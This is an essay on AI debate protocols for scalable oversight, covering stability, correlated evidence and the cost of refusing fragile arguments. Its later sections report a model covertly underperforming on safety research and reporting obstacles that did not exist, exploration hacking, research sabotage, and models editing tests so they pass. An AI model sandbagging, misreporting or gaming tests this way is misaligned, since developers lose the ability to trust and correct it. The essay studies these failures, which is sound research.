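Chiesa and colleagues mainly study whether a judge can check an AI system's conclusion without learning the confidential data behind it, such as a patient's records. They show that this is impossible in general, even with a debate. To extend the result to debate, they prove that the judge doesn't need a separate opponent if the honest opponent can do its part in a reasonable amount of time. The judge can run the honest opponent as a program and talk only to the claimant. This keeps the guarantees of the debate, but the judge has to do the opponent's work as well as its own.

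The opponent in doubly-efficient debate repeats the whole computation, whereas the challenger in Li and colleagues' protocol only solves a small linear program and draws a random number, which any laptop can do. The challenger needs no knowledge of the debate's subject. The protocol's guarantee therefore doesn't rely on the resource that debate was meant to exploit, a second system that understands the subject as well as the first. A knowledgeable challenger could still do better than the guarantee by picking subclaims that it has reason to doubt.

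The reduction doesn't cover debates in which the honest opponent needs enormous amounts of computation, such as the original game between unlimited debaters. It also assumes that the judge already has an honest opponent to run. This is trivial if the opponent only draws random numbers, but an opponent that has to understand the subject must be trained. One way to train it is to reward it for finding flaws in another system's work.

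Chiesa and colleagues also offer another way around the 2025 theorem. Suppose everyone who answers a question adds a digital signature, which others can check but not forge. The prover asks all its questions, collects the signed answers, and gives the judge a short proof that it holds a valid signature for every answer and that the answers lead to the claimed result. The judge doesn't have to ask any questions, and the method also works for fragile arguments. It requires trust in the people who sign, but not an honest opponent or a robust argument. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) pursues a related idea, certificates that a system can maintain while running a computation that relies on answers like these.

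Signatures reduce the judge's work, but not the total number of human judgements an argument needs. People would still have to assess all 10,000 leaves of the conjunctive argument. Signatures save work overall when many arguments use the same steps. For example, people could reuse a signed answer about how a library function behaves for every later software change that calls the function.

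## Can independent evidence make a fragile argument trustworthy?

A claimant with a fragile argument could support each judgement in it with more evidence, so that a single mistake no longer overturns the conclusion. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works if there is enough independent evidence. Their method replaces each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence.

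The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1950s how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. One answer is to install three copies of each part and use the majority output. If each copy fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more fail at once only about 0.03% of the time.

In a debate about software, one step might be the claim that a library function returns times in UTC. The judge could check it against the documentation, the source code and a test run. If the documentation is out of date, the judge can reject it because the other two agree with each other and not with it.

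### What the theorem gives

The theorem's condition is called s-supportedness. Every question in the argument that humans judge must have s pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability above 1 − ε/4n, whatever the other pieces show. Here n is the length of the original question, and ε is the size of the errors the argument must withstand.

At every level of the argument tree, κ copies of the argument below a subclaim vote to settle it, and each copy uses fresh evidence. With d levels, each original judgement therefore needs s = κ<sup>d</sup> pieces of evidence. For eleven copies and four levels, that is 14,641 pieces, which few real questions have.

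If the condition holds, the new argument almost always reaches the same conclusion as the old one. It is also stable in the sense of the 2025 paper, with λ = 1/2, so errors below ε in the evidence cause an error of less than ε/2 in the claim it supports.

The earlier conjunctive argument had 20 true steps, and independent estimates of 95% for each step gave the conclusion a probability of only 36%. If each step instead rests on 11 independent pieces of evidence, and the estimator gives each piece a 95% chance of being right, a majority of the 11 would be wrong about six times in a million for each step. The conclusion's probability is then 99.99%.

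Votes also protect against real mistakes. If 11 independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. An argument with 1,000 steps, each decided by such a vote, has a 74% chance of being right at every step. With 21 pieces per step, the chance is 99.9%.

### Evidence that fails together

Suppose instead that in 5% of cases a common cause makes every piece wrong, perhaps because they are all based on the same mistaken specification. The remaining errors are independent, and each piece is still right 90% of the time overall.

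| Pieces of evidence | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

More evidence of the same kind can't bring the error below 5%. A judge who checks the pieces one at a time won't notice the problem, because each piece is right 90% of the time in both cases.

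Weaker connections also limit what a vote can achieve. A 2026 forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, applies a formula for this limit. If the errors of any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of c, then m pieces are worth only m / (1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, even a billion pieces are worth no more than 100 independent ones. No expert has checked the note, according to its author, but the formula is standard in statistics.

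Comparing the pieces in pairs to look for correlations isn't enough either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that groups of results can depend on each other even when no two are correlated. Suppose six of the 11 pieces, chosen at random, are wrong together in 3.7% of cases, exactly one is wrong in 88%, and none in the rest. Each piece is still right 90% of the time, and no two pieces are correlated. But the majority is wrong 3.7% of the time, more than 100 times as often as if the errors were independent.

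These figures also assume that nobody chose the questions because the evidence on them is misleading. A prover that had learned which questions tend to have misleading evidence could build its argument on those questions, and the majority might then be wrong most of the time.

### Why voting puts safety at stake

Prover-estimator debate normally needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. That changes when the stability comes from voting. The debate then establishes what most of the evidence indicates, and the judge uses that to decide whether the original claim is true. If the pieces of evidence share an error, the judge will accept a false claim even when both debaters describe the evidence accurately.

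The protocol can't detect whether pieces of evidence are independent. People can judge whether each piece holds up, but their answers don't show why the pieces agree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone would have to establish independence by other means.

Their July 2026 revision omits the construction, which no longer works under the corrected definition of stability. The first version limited the estimator's error on each piece *given* what the other pieces showed, which ruled out estimates that treated many pieces as failing together. The revision limits only the error on each piece taken alone.

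If an argument has 20 true steps and 11 pieces of evidence for each, a dishonest estimator can assume that exactly one step is false because six of its pieces are wrong, without saying which step or which pieces. The estimator then gives each piece a 97.3% chance of being right and the conclusion a 0% chance. This makes ρ about 37, compared with 20 without the evidence. So voting can make the individual steps much more reliable, but it doesn't make a long chain of them stable.

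### Could a judge recognize independent evidence?

Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a human judge could accurately tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. They left this question for experiments.

A judge can at least ask where each piece of evidence came from. If one programmer wrote both the documentation and the test from the same specification, both probably repeat any mistakes in it. An opposing debater that knows about the common source can point it out.

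However, both debaters may be unaware of a common cause, and then the original problem returns. Eleven pieces of evidence contain 462 groups of six, and a hidden common cause behind any of these groups could produce a wrong majority, so the claim that no such cause exists is itself a fragile argument. The forum note suggests debating independence recursively but says this could lead to an infinite regress.

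Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect this to be a serious problem when AI systems do safety research. The systems share weights and training data, the people who review their work share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. In one of their examples, an AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

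Suppose each paper reports one test, which a safe system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the judge starts at even odds, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test, the probability is still about 9%.

A judge could rely on a few key papers, which would make the connections easier to examine. Bowkis and colleagues note that the judge would then have to trust whoever chose the papers. They conclude that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. They propose testing AI systems on sets of related events to see whether their predictions account for the connections.

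### When people are the common cause

Even if the evidence is independent, the people who assess it may all make the same mistake. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. Asking more people reduces random errors but not a bias they all share.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a protocol that doesn't need human errors to be independent. It assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, and that nobody knows which ones. The challenger proposes a rule that picks out at most 1% of questions as suspect, and may rewrite people's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computation, the claimant can win exactly when it has an argument that survives any such rewriting. Irving is less sure what happens when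 the debaters' computation is limited.

Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption for their robust computations. They consider it natural because human judgement is error-prone, so a result that depended on a few answers would not mean much anyway.

It is hard to decide what the 1% refers to. If it means 1% of the questions people normally face, debaters could end up asking questions so strange that nearly all fall within the 1% that people get wrong. The limit can also allow the challenger to change too many answers, as a commenter on Irving's post worried. If questions about a certain drug make up less than 1% of the total, the challenger can change every answer that bears on the drug, so no argument about it can withstand the challenge.

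The limit could instead apply to the questions that trained debaters actually ask. Developers can record these questions, but they have less reason to believe that people answer them correctly 99% of the time, because the questions are unusual.

Another commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. One suggestion was to have teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions, although experts can share a blind spot too. A second suggestion was to raise the limit until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the work can tolerate, which may be less than people make.

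### Many studies or one long deduction

Extra evidence helps most when each piece supports the conclusion independently. Suppose 11 studies all find that a drug works, and we accept whatever the majority finds. Each study depends on three steps being done correctly: choosing the patients, measuring the results and analysing them. The argument has 33 steps in total, but someone would have to find fault with six studies to overturn it. Its fractional block sensitivity is 5.5, compared with 33 for a single deduction with 33 steps.

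Barnes's physics debaters could perhaps have argued this way. For the melting ice cube, an honest debater could compare the weight of the ice with the weight of the water it displaces, and also describe what happens in a glass. But studies of a drug are rarely fully independent. They may use the same questionnaire, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

There is often no independent way to reach the conclusion of a long deduction. People can test a mathematical claim on examples, but the examples may all mislead in the same way. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for any n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257. Someone who checked the first 900 million cases would have found no counterexample, because those cases were all too small.

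Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope debates could treat the two types of claim differently. Debaters would have to give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and could use prover-estimator debate for claims based on noisy evidence. That leaves long deductions whose steps are matters of opinion. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of these, and arithmetic supports this view. If people are right about each step 99% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be right about every step in only about one in 23,000 arguments of 1,000 steps.

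Jacob Pfau's proposed debates about textbook proofs fall between these types. Suppose a textbook proves that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root. The judge can't see the proof and has to decide whether it uses Liouville's theorem, a result about functions of complex numbers. The honest debater might point out that Liouville's theorem appears in the previous section, that it gives a very short proof, and that many similar books use it.

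The honest debater's three reasons share the assumption that the author follows custom. If the author preferred an unusual proof, all three would point to the wrong answer. Pfau intended these problems as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next, and found it unclear what would count as independent evidence for such advice.

Since the answer is in the book, experimenters could at least measure how often such reasons fail together. If five kinds of reason were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 6% of questions. If it were wrong on 15% instead, the errors would have to be connected, even if neither the debaters nor the judge could say how.

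## What is lost if both kinds of argument are refused?

Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol keep obfuscated arguments from winning by rejecting fragile honest arguments along with them. To illustrate what this loses, suppose a system answers 100 questions. It has stable arguments for 60 of its answers, fragile honest arguments for 25 and obfuscated arguments for 15, so 85 of the answers are true.

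| What the judge does | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every argument | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Refuses fragile and obfuscated arguments | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Tells the two kinds apart perfectly | 85 | 0 | 15 |

Refusing both kinds of argument prevents all 15 errors but also rejects 25 of the 85 true answers, or 29%. Accepting these 40 doubtful answers is worthwhile only if the harm from a false answer is less than about 1.7 times the benefit of a true one (25 divided by 15). That may be true of film recommendations but is unlikely to be true of questions about drug safety.

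The table understates the errors of the judge who accepts everything, because the number of false answers will rise above 15. This judge rewards a long defence of a falsehood as much as a long defence of the truth. A debater then has no reason to look for the true answer when a false one is easier to find or more welcome, so training will produce more obfuscated arguments.

A few wrong verdicts can also lead to many mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the debaters never see the right answers, only the judge's verdicts. It proves that for any number d above 1, there are problems that a good learner masters after d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner's mistakes on these problems grow in proportion to d times k. If d is 20, for example, 15 wrong verdicts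 could lead to something like 300 mistakes. These are worst cases built for a proof, and debates between language models may be nowhere near as bad, but they are still a reason to lean towards refusing both kinds of argument.

### Which questions would go unanswered?

One obvious loss is the ability to argue that a long plan is safe. Suppose an AI system proposes a 400-step plan for moving a hospital's records to new software, and the hospital asks whether it will lose any data. "No step loses data" is a conjunctive claim with a fractional block sensitivity of 400, far above any limit that designers are likely to set. A claim that step 212 overwrites a table is easy to defend because the judge can look at that step. Debaters can therefore show that a plan is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe, provided they know where the danger is.

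If both kinds of argument are refused, people sometimes won't learn that a plan is harmful. Barnes and Christiano wanted a model that recommends a plan because of its expected consequences to tell people what those consequences are. But a model may expect a plan to go wrong only because many similar plans did, and then its warning may rest on a fragile argument too. If the judge refuses a true warning that a hospital's plan will lose patients' data, and the hospital goes ahead, the data are lost even though nobody accepted a falsehood. So refusal is safe only if people hold off on acting while the question is open.

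Barnes and Christiano hypothesized that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning through its implications step by step and by generalizing from data. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. They thought that for much of what a model knows, there would be an argument that a human could follow one step at a time, though it might be extremely long.

One example of what could be lost is the knowledge of Christiano's hypothetical model that learns to translate without seeing any translations. Such knowledge can be unstable even though it rests on a huge number of sentences. Suppose a million sentences each give a slight hint about which of two meanings a word has, and 510,000 of them favour the right one. If the hints are independent, this is overwhelming evidence, because a fair coin would practically never land so unevenly in a million tosses. Yet if the claimant presents it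 as a majority vote, reversing 10,001 of the 510,000 hints overturns the result, so the fractional block sensitivity is about 51.

With a limit of 4, a majority vote passes only if at least two-thirds of the evidence agrees, and with a limit of 2, all of it must agree. Designers could raise the limit, but the judge would still have to decide what a given sentence suggests about the word, which is hard for someone who can't read the language.

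Lechner and colleagues think that an AI system's advantage over people will probably come less from raw computation than from having learned facts about the world that people don't know. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This task looks intractable in general, and AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. If Lechner and colleagues are right, debate may do worst on the questions where people most need help from AI. But people can check some answers without debate. For example, a laboratory can measure a protein's shape and compare it with AlphaFold's prediction.

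### Choosing between research proposals

Nobody can look up whether a proposed experiment is worth running. UK AISI warns that research taste and research plans may be hard to defend with deductive arguments. If debate refuses arguments for research proposals because they are hard to check, a developer might be tempted to let a model judge the proposals by itself.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters felt strongly confident.

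The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues put the figure for other researchers at 77%. A random guesser would do as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time, and the best of ten guessers would do so about a third of the time, so even 60% is weak evidence of skill. Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

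The researchers found the task hard as well. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only confident judgements. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, which is the sort of mistake an opponent in a debate could point out.

TASTE measures agreement among researchers, and nobody ran the experiments to see which would have been useful. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark gives no reason to trust a model's unaided verdict where debate gives no answer, though models might do better with more time and information.

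### Doubting the argument or the answer

The severity of the loss depends partly on whether fragile arguments deserve any trust. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify. Li and colleagues distrust long deductions from fuzzy judgements and see the restriction to such verifiable arguments as natural.

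Both views can be right, because an answer can be more trustworthy than the argument for it. Suppose a doctor's diagnoses have been right in 900 out of 1,000 similar cases. To explain a new diagnosis to a layperson, the doctor writes out an argument of 100 steps, each of which is 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent and all are necessary, the argument has only a 37% chance of holding. Li and colleagues would be right to distrust it, but the diagnosis is still about 90% likely to be correct. A judge who ignores the diagnosis because the argument is unreliable loses useful information.

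The doctor could instead argue from the track record. A record of 900 successes in 1,000 cases is more than enough to show that the doctor is usually right, since about 400 of those successes would have to be mistaken before they stopped being the majority. This gives a fractional block sensitivity of about 2.25. So some expert judgements may have a stable argument from experience even when their only argument from first principles is fragile.

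This works if people eventually found out the truth in the earlier cases and the new case resembles them. But an AI system that knew which cases people could check might answer those honestly and lie about the rest. For decisions that debate can't verify, Barnes and Christiano saw two options. Researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find grounds for trusting what models learn from data without checking each answer by debate.

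### When no answer counts as safe

UK AISI's May 2025 safety case sketch describes how a developer might rely on debate in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the sketch, an AI company uses an AI agent to do research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

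The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The debates cover whether its answers are true and whether each action is the right next step. The sketch assumes that the agent will still make some mistakes and that serious harm would take many bad actions.

The safety case sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind. UK AISI expects the protocol to return no answer when an argument isn't stable. It considers this safe, but says the protocol isn't very useful if stability fails for a large share of the relevant questions. The sketch's diagram has an empty box for evidence that answers are stable.

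Even a modest share of open questions could be a serious problem for an agent like this. If debate left one question in ten open, and each paper depended on 20 separate questions, only about 12% of papers would have every question settled, assuming the gaps are independent. For an AI research company, the share of finished projects it can trust matters more than the share of individual questions that debate settles.

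The final check that UK AISI proposes makes this worse. The company would hold several debates about the finished paper, on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims, and use the paper only if it passed every one. If each debate wrongly failed a sound paper 5% of the time, ten independent debates would reject about 40% of sound papers. "This paper contains no untrue claims" is also a conjunctive claim, so the company would probably have to debate the paper's claims one by one to keep it from being refused as fragile.

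UK AISI suggests that aiming only for honesty instead of accuracy might make it possible to relax the stability requirement. A system that honestly reported a mistaken belief would then meet the standard. That might allow answers to some of the questions lost by refusing both kinds of argument, but people would have to decide how far to rely on the system's beliefs.

### Arguments that a debater never makes

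UK AISI lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and an exploration guarantee as separate requirements. The exploration guarantee is needed because training can reinforce only what a model tries. If a model strategically withholds a strong counterargument every time, training can't reward it for using that counterargument. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking. An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model isn't missing substantial reward in this way.

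Nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee. One idea is to draw many attempts from a model that developers trust, keep the best ones, and use their rewards to estimate how much reward the trained model should be able to get. If the trained model gets much less, it may be holding back. Another idea is to train a separate model to predict whether further exploration would lead to higher reward. UK AISI strongly expects that new methods for looking inside models will be necessary.

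Refusing fragile arguments can't replace such a guarantee, because a rule about which arguments to accept has no effect on arguments that nobody makes. In prover-estimator debate, an estimator that deliberately gave poor probabilities could let a lying prover collect rewards. Li and colleagues' protocol is less vulnerable to this, since an ordinary program can play the challenger.

The claimant can still withhold a stable argument in either protocol. Suppose it knows a stable argument that a certain experiment would expose a fault in its own training, but it presents a fragile one instead and the judge refuses it. To the developers, this looks like another true claim that has no stable argument. If they have come to expect many refusals, they have little reason to investigate.

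*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has seen something similar outside debate. On otherwise matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of hidden grading criteria when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as improving capabilities. In some of its safety work, the model reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag most sessions.

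There is no evidence that the model did this strategically. A simpler explanation, which thezvi quotes, is that it found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. The motive makes little difference to a developer who counts refusals. A debater that behaved like this would lose on true claims it could have defended, and the developer couldn't tell why from the count.

### What caution costs a developer

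Competitiveness is how close a safely trained system comes, in ability and cost, to one trained without the safety method. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) distinguishes training competitiveness, the cost of producing the system, from performance competitiveness, how well the finished system does.

Barnes and Christiano set a demanding standard for both kinds of argument. If a model can efficiently find the right answer to a problem, their ideal mechanism would favour that answer, using a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation. A protocol that refuses fragile arguments fails this standard whenever a model can efficiently find the right answer but has no stable argument for it.

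Stable arguments also take computation to check, because Li and colleagues' protocol has to repeat each debate many times to catch a lie. They describe the limit ρ as a trade-off, because a higher limit admits more sensitive arguments but requires more computation to check them. For an argument with ten levels, raising the limit from 2 to 3 multiplies the number of debates by about 58. In UK AISI's plan, this computation would continue after training, since debates would go on evaluating every answer and action.

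Writing out the whole argument tree would avoid refusals, at least where people agree about every step, but Li and colleagues consider this infeasible in most cases. UK AISI adds that turning what a model has learned from experience into deductive arguments might require very large trees. Training debaters until honesty is their best strategy could therefore be slow.

A less visible loss is that the model learns little from questions where both kinds of argument are refused. True and false answers to these questions earn nearly the same reward, so training hardly pushes the model towards either. In the earlier example with 20 steps, a fragile honest argument earned 0.05 and an obfuscated one earned nothing, while a stable argument earned 0.25.

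Users can still ask the finished model a question whose arguments were refused during training, and it will probably answer with whatever it has learned elsewhere. To make it decline, the developers would also have to train it to say that it doesn't know.

### Could a model learn the rest from checkable questions?

The answers might be good even if both kinds of argument are refused. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI argued that experience with current models gives strong reason to expect them to generalize usably from questions with checkable answers to looser ones. In his view, the practical relevance of debate then depends on how many resources it takes to make that generalization more reliable using debate.

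If he is right, refusing both kinds of argument could produce more true answers than accepting both. Suppose the model in the invented example trains only on the 60 questions with stable arguments and then gets 80% of the other 40 right. It would have 92 true answers, compared with 85 for the judge who accepted every argument. But nobody would know which eight of its answers were false.

In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described the default approach as training a model on cases its developers can verify, using it on cases they can't, and hoping that it works out. He called existing methods inadequate for scalable oversight, even ignoring the possibility that models deceive their developers.

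Results on research tasks are mixed. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks, as Baig and colleagues point out, but scored near chance on TASTE. Models appear to do much better when experiments can answer the question. In P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026), a model designs a series of experiments on an AI research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. Across eight such tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

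One would expect this pattern if training mostly improves the skills that developers can score. But the difference could also arise because a model taking TasteVal can correct a bad idea after seeing the results, while a model taking TASTE has to judge an untested proposal once. Other possible causes are TASTE's small size and researchers preferring the wrong proposals.

### The pressure to accept unchecked answers

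A less careful developer could accept all 100 arguments in the invented example. Its model would get a strong training signal on every question, and its product would answer them all. Since users can't pick out the false answers either, the product would seem right 100 times, while a careful rival's product would answer 60 questions and decline the rest. The less careful product would actually give 85 true answers and 15 false ones, against the rival's 60 true answers. Competitors would therefore feel more pressure to drop the safety method than the difference in ability justifies.

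The less careful developer might not end up with the more capable system. Li and colleagues mention that even slightly misconfigured training for software engineering often leads models to cheat, for example by editing tests so that they always pass. In some cases this has spread to dishonest and harmful behaviour unrelated to coding. Rewarding obfuscated arguments might have similar effects. If so, the developer would lose some of its lead once customers relied on the system for work they could check.

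The strength of the pressure depends on what share of questions have only fragile arguments. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of that share, so the 25 in the example could just as well be 2 or 70. UK AISI listed whether stability is a real problem as a question for experiments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

An experimenter could estimate the share for one field by collecting questions with known answers and giving a capable model plenty of time to build an argument tree for each true answer. The next steps would be to calculate the fractional block sensitivity at every split, test whether the model can judge its subclaims correctly, and count how many trees pass. The estimate would overstate the loss if the model missed stable arguments that a better model would find. The share would also vary by field, since a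 historian can often draw on several independent documents, while an engineer planning a long migration may have only one chain of steps.
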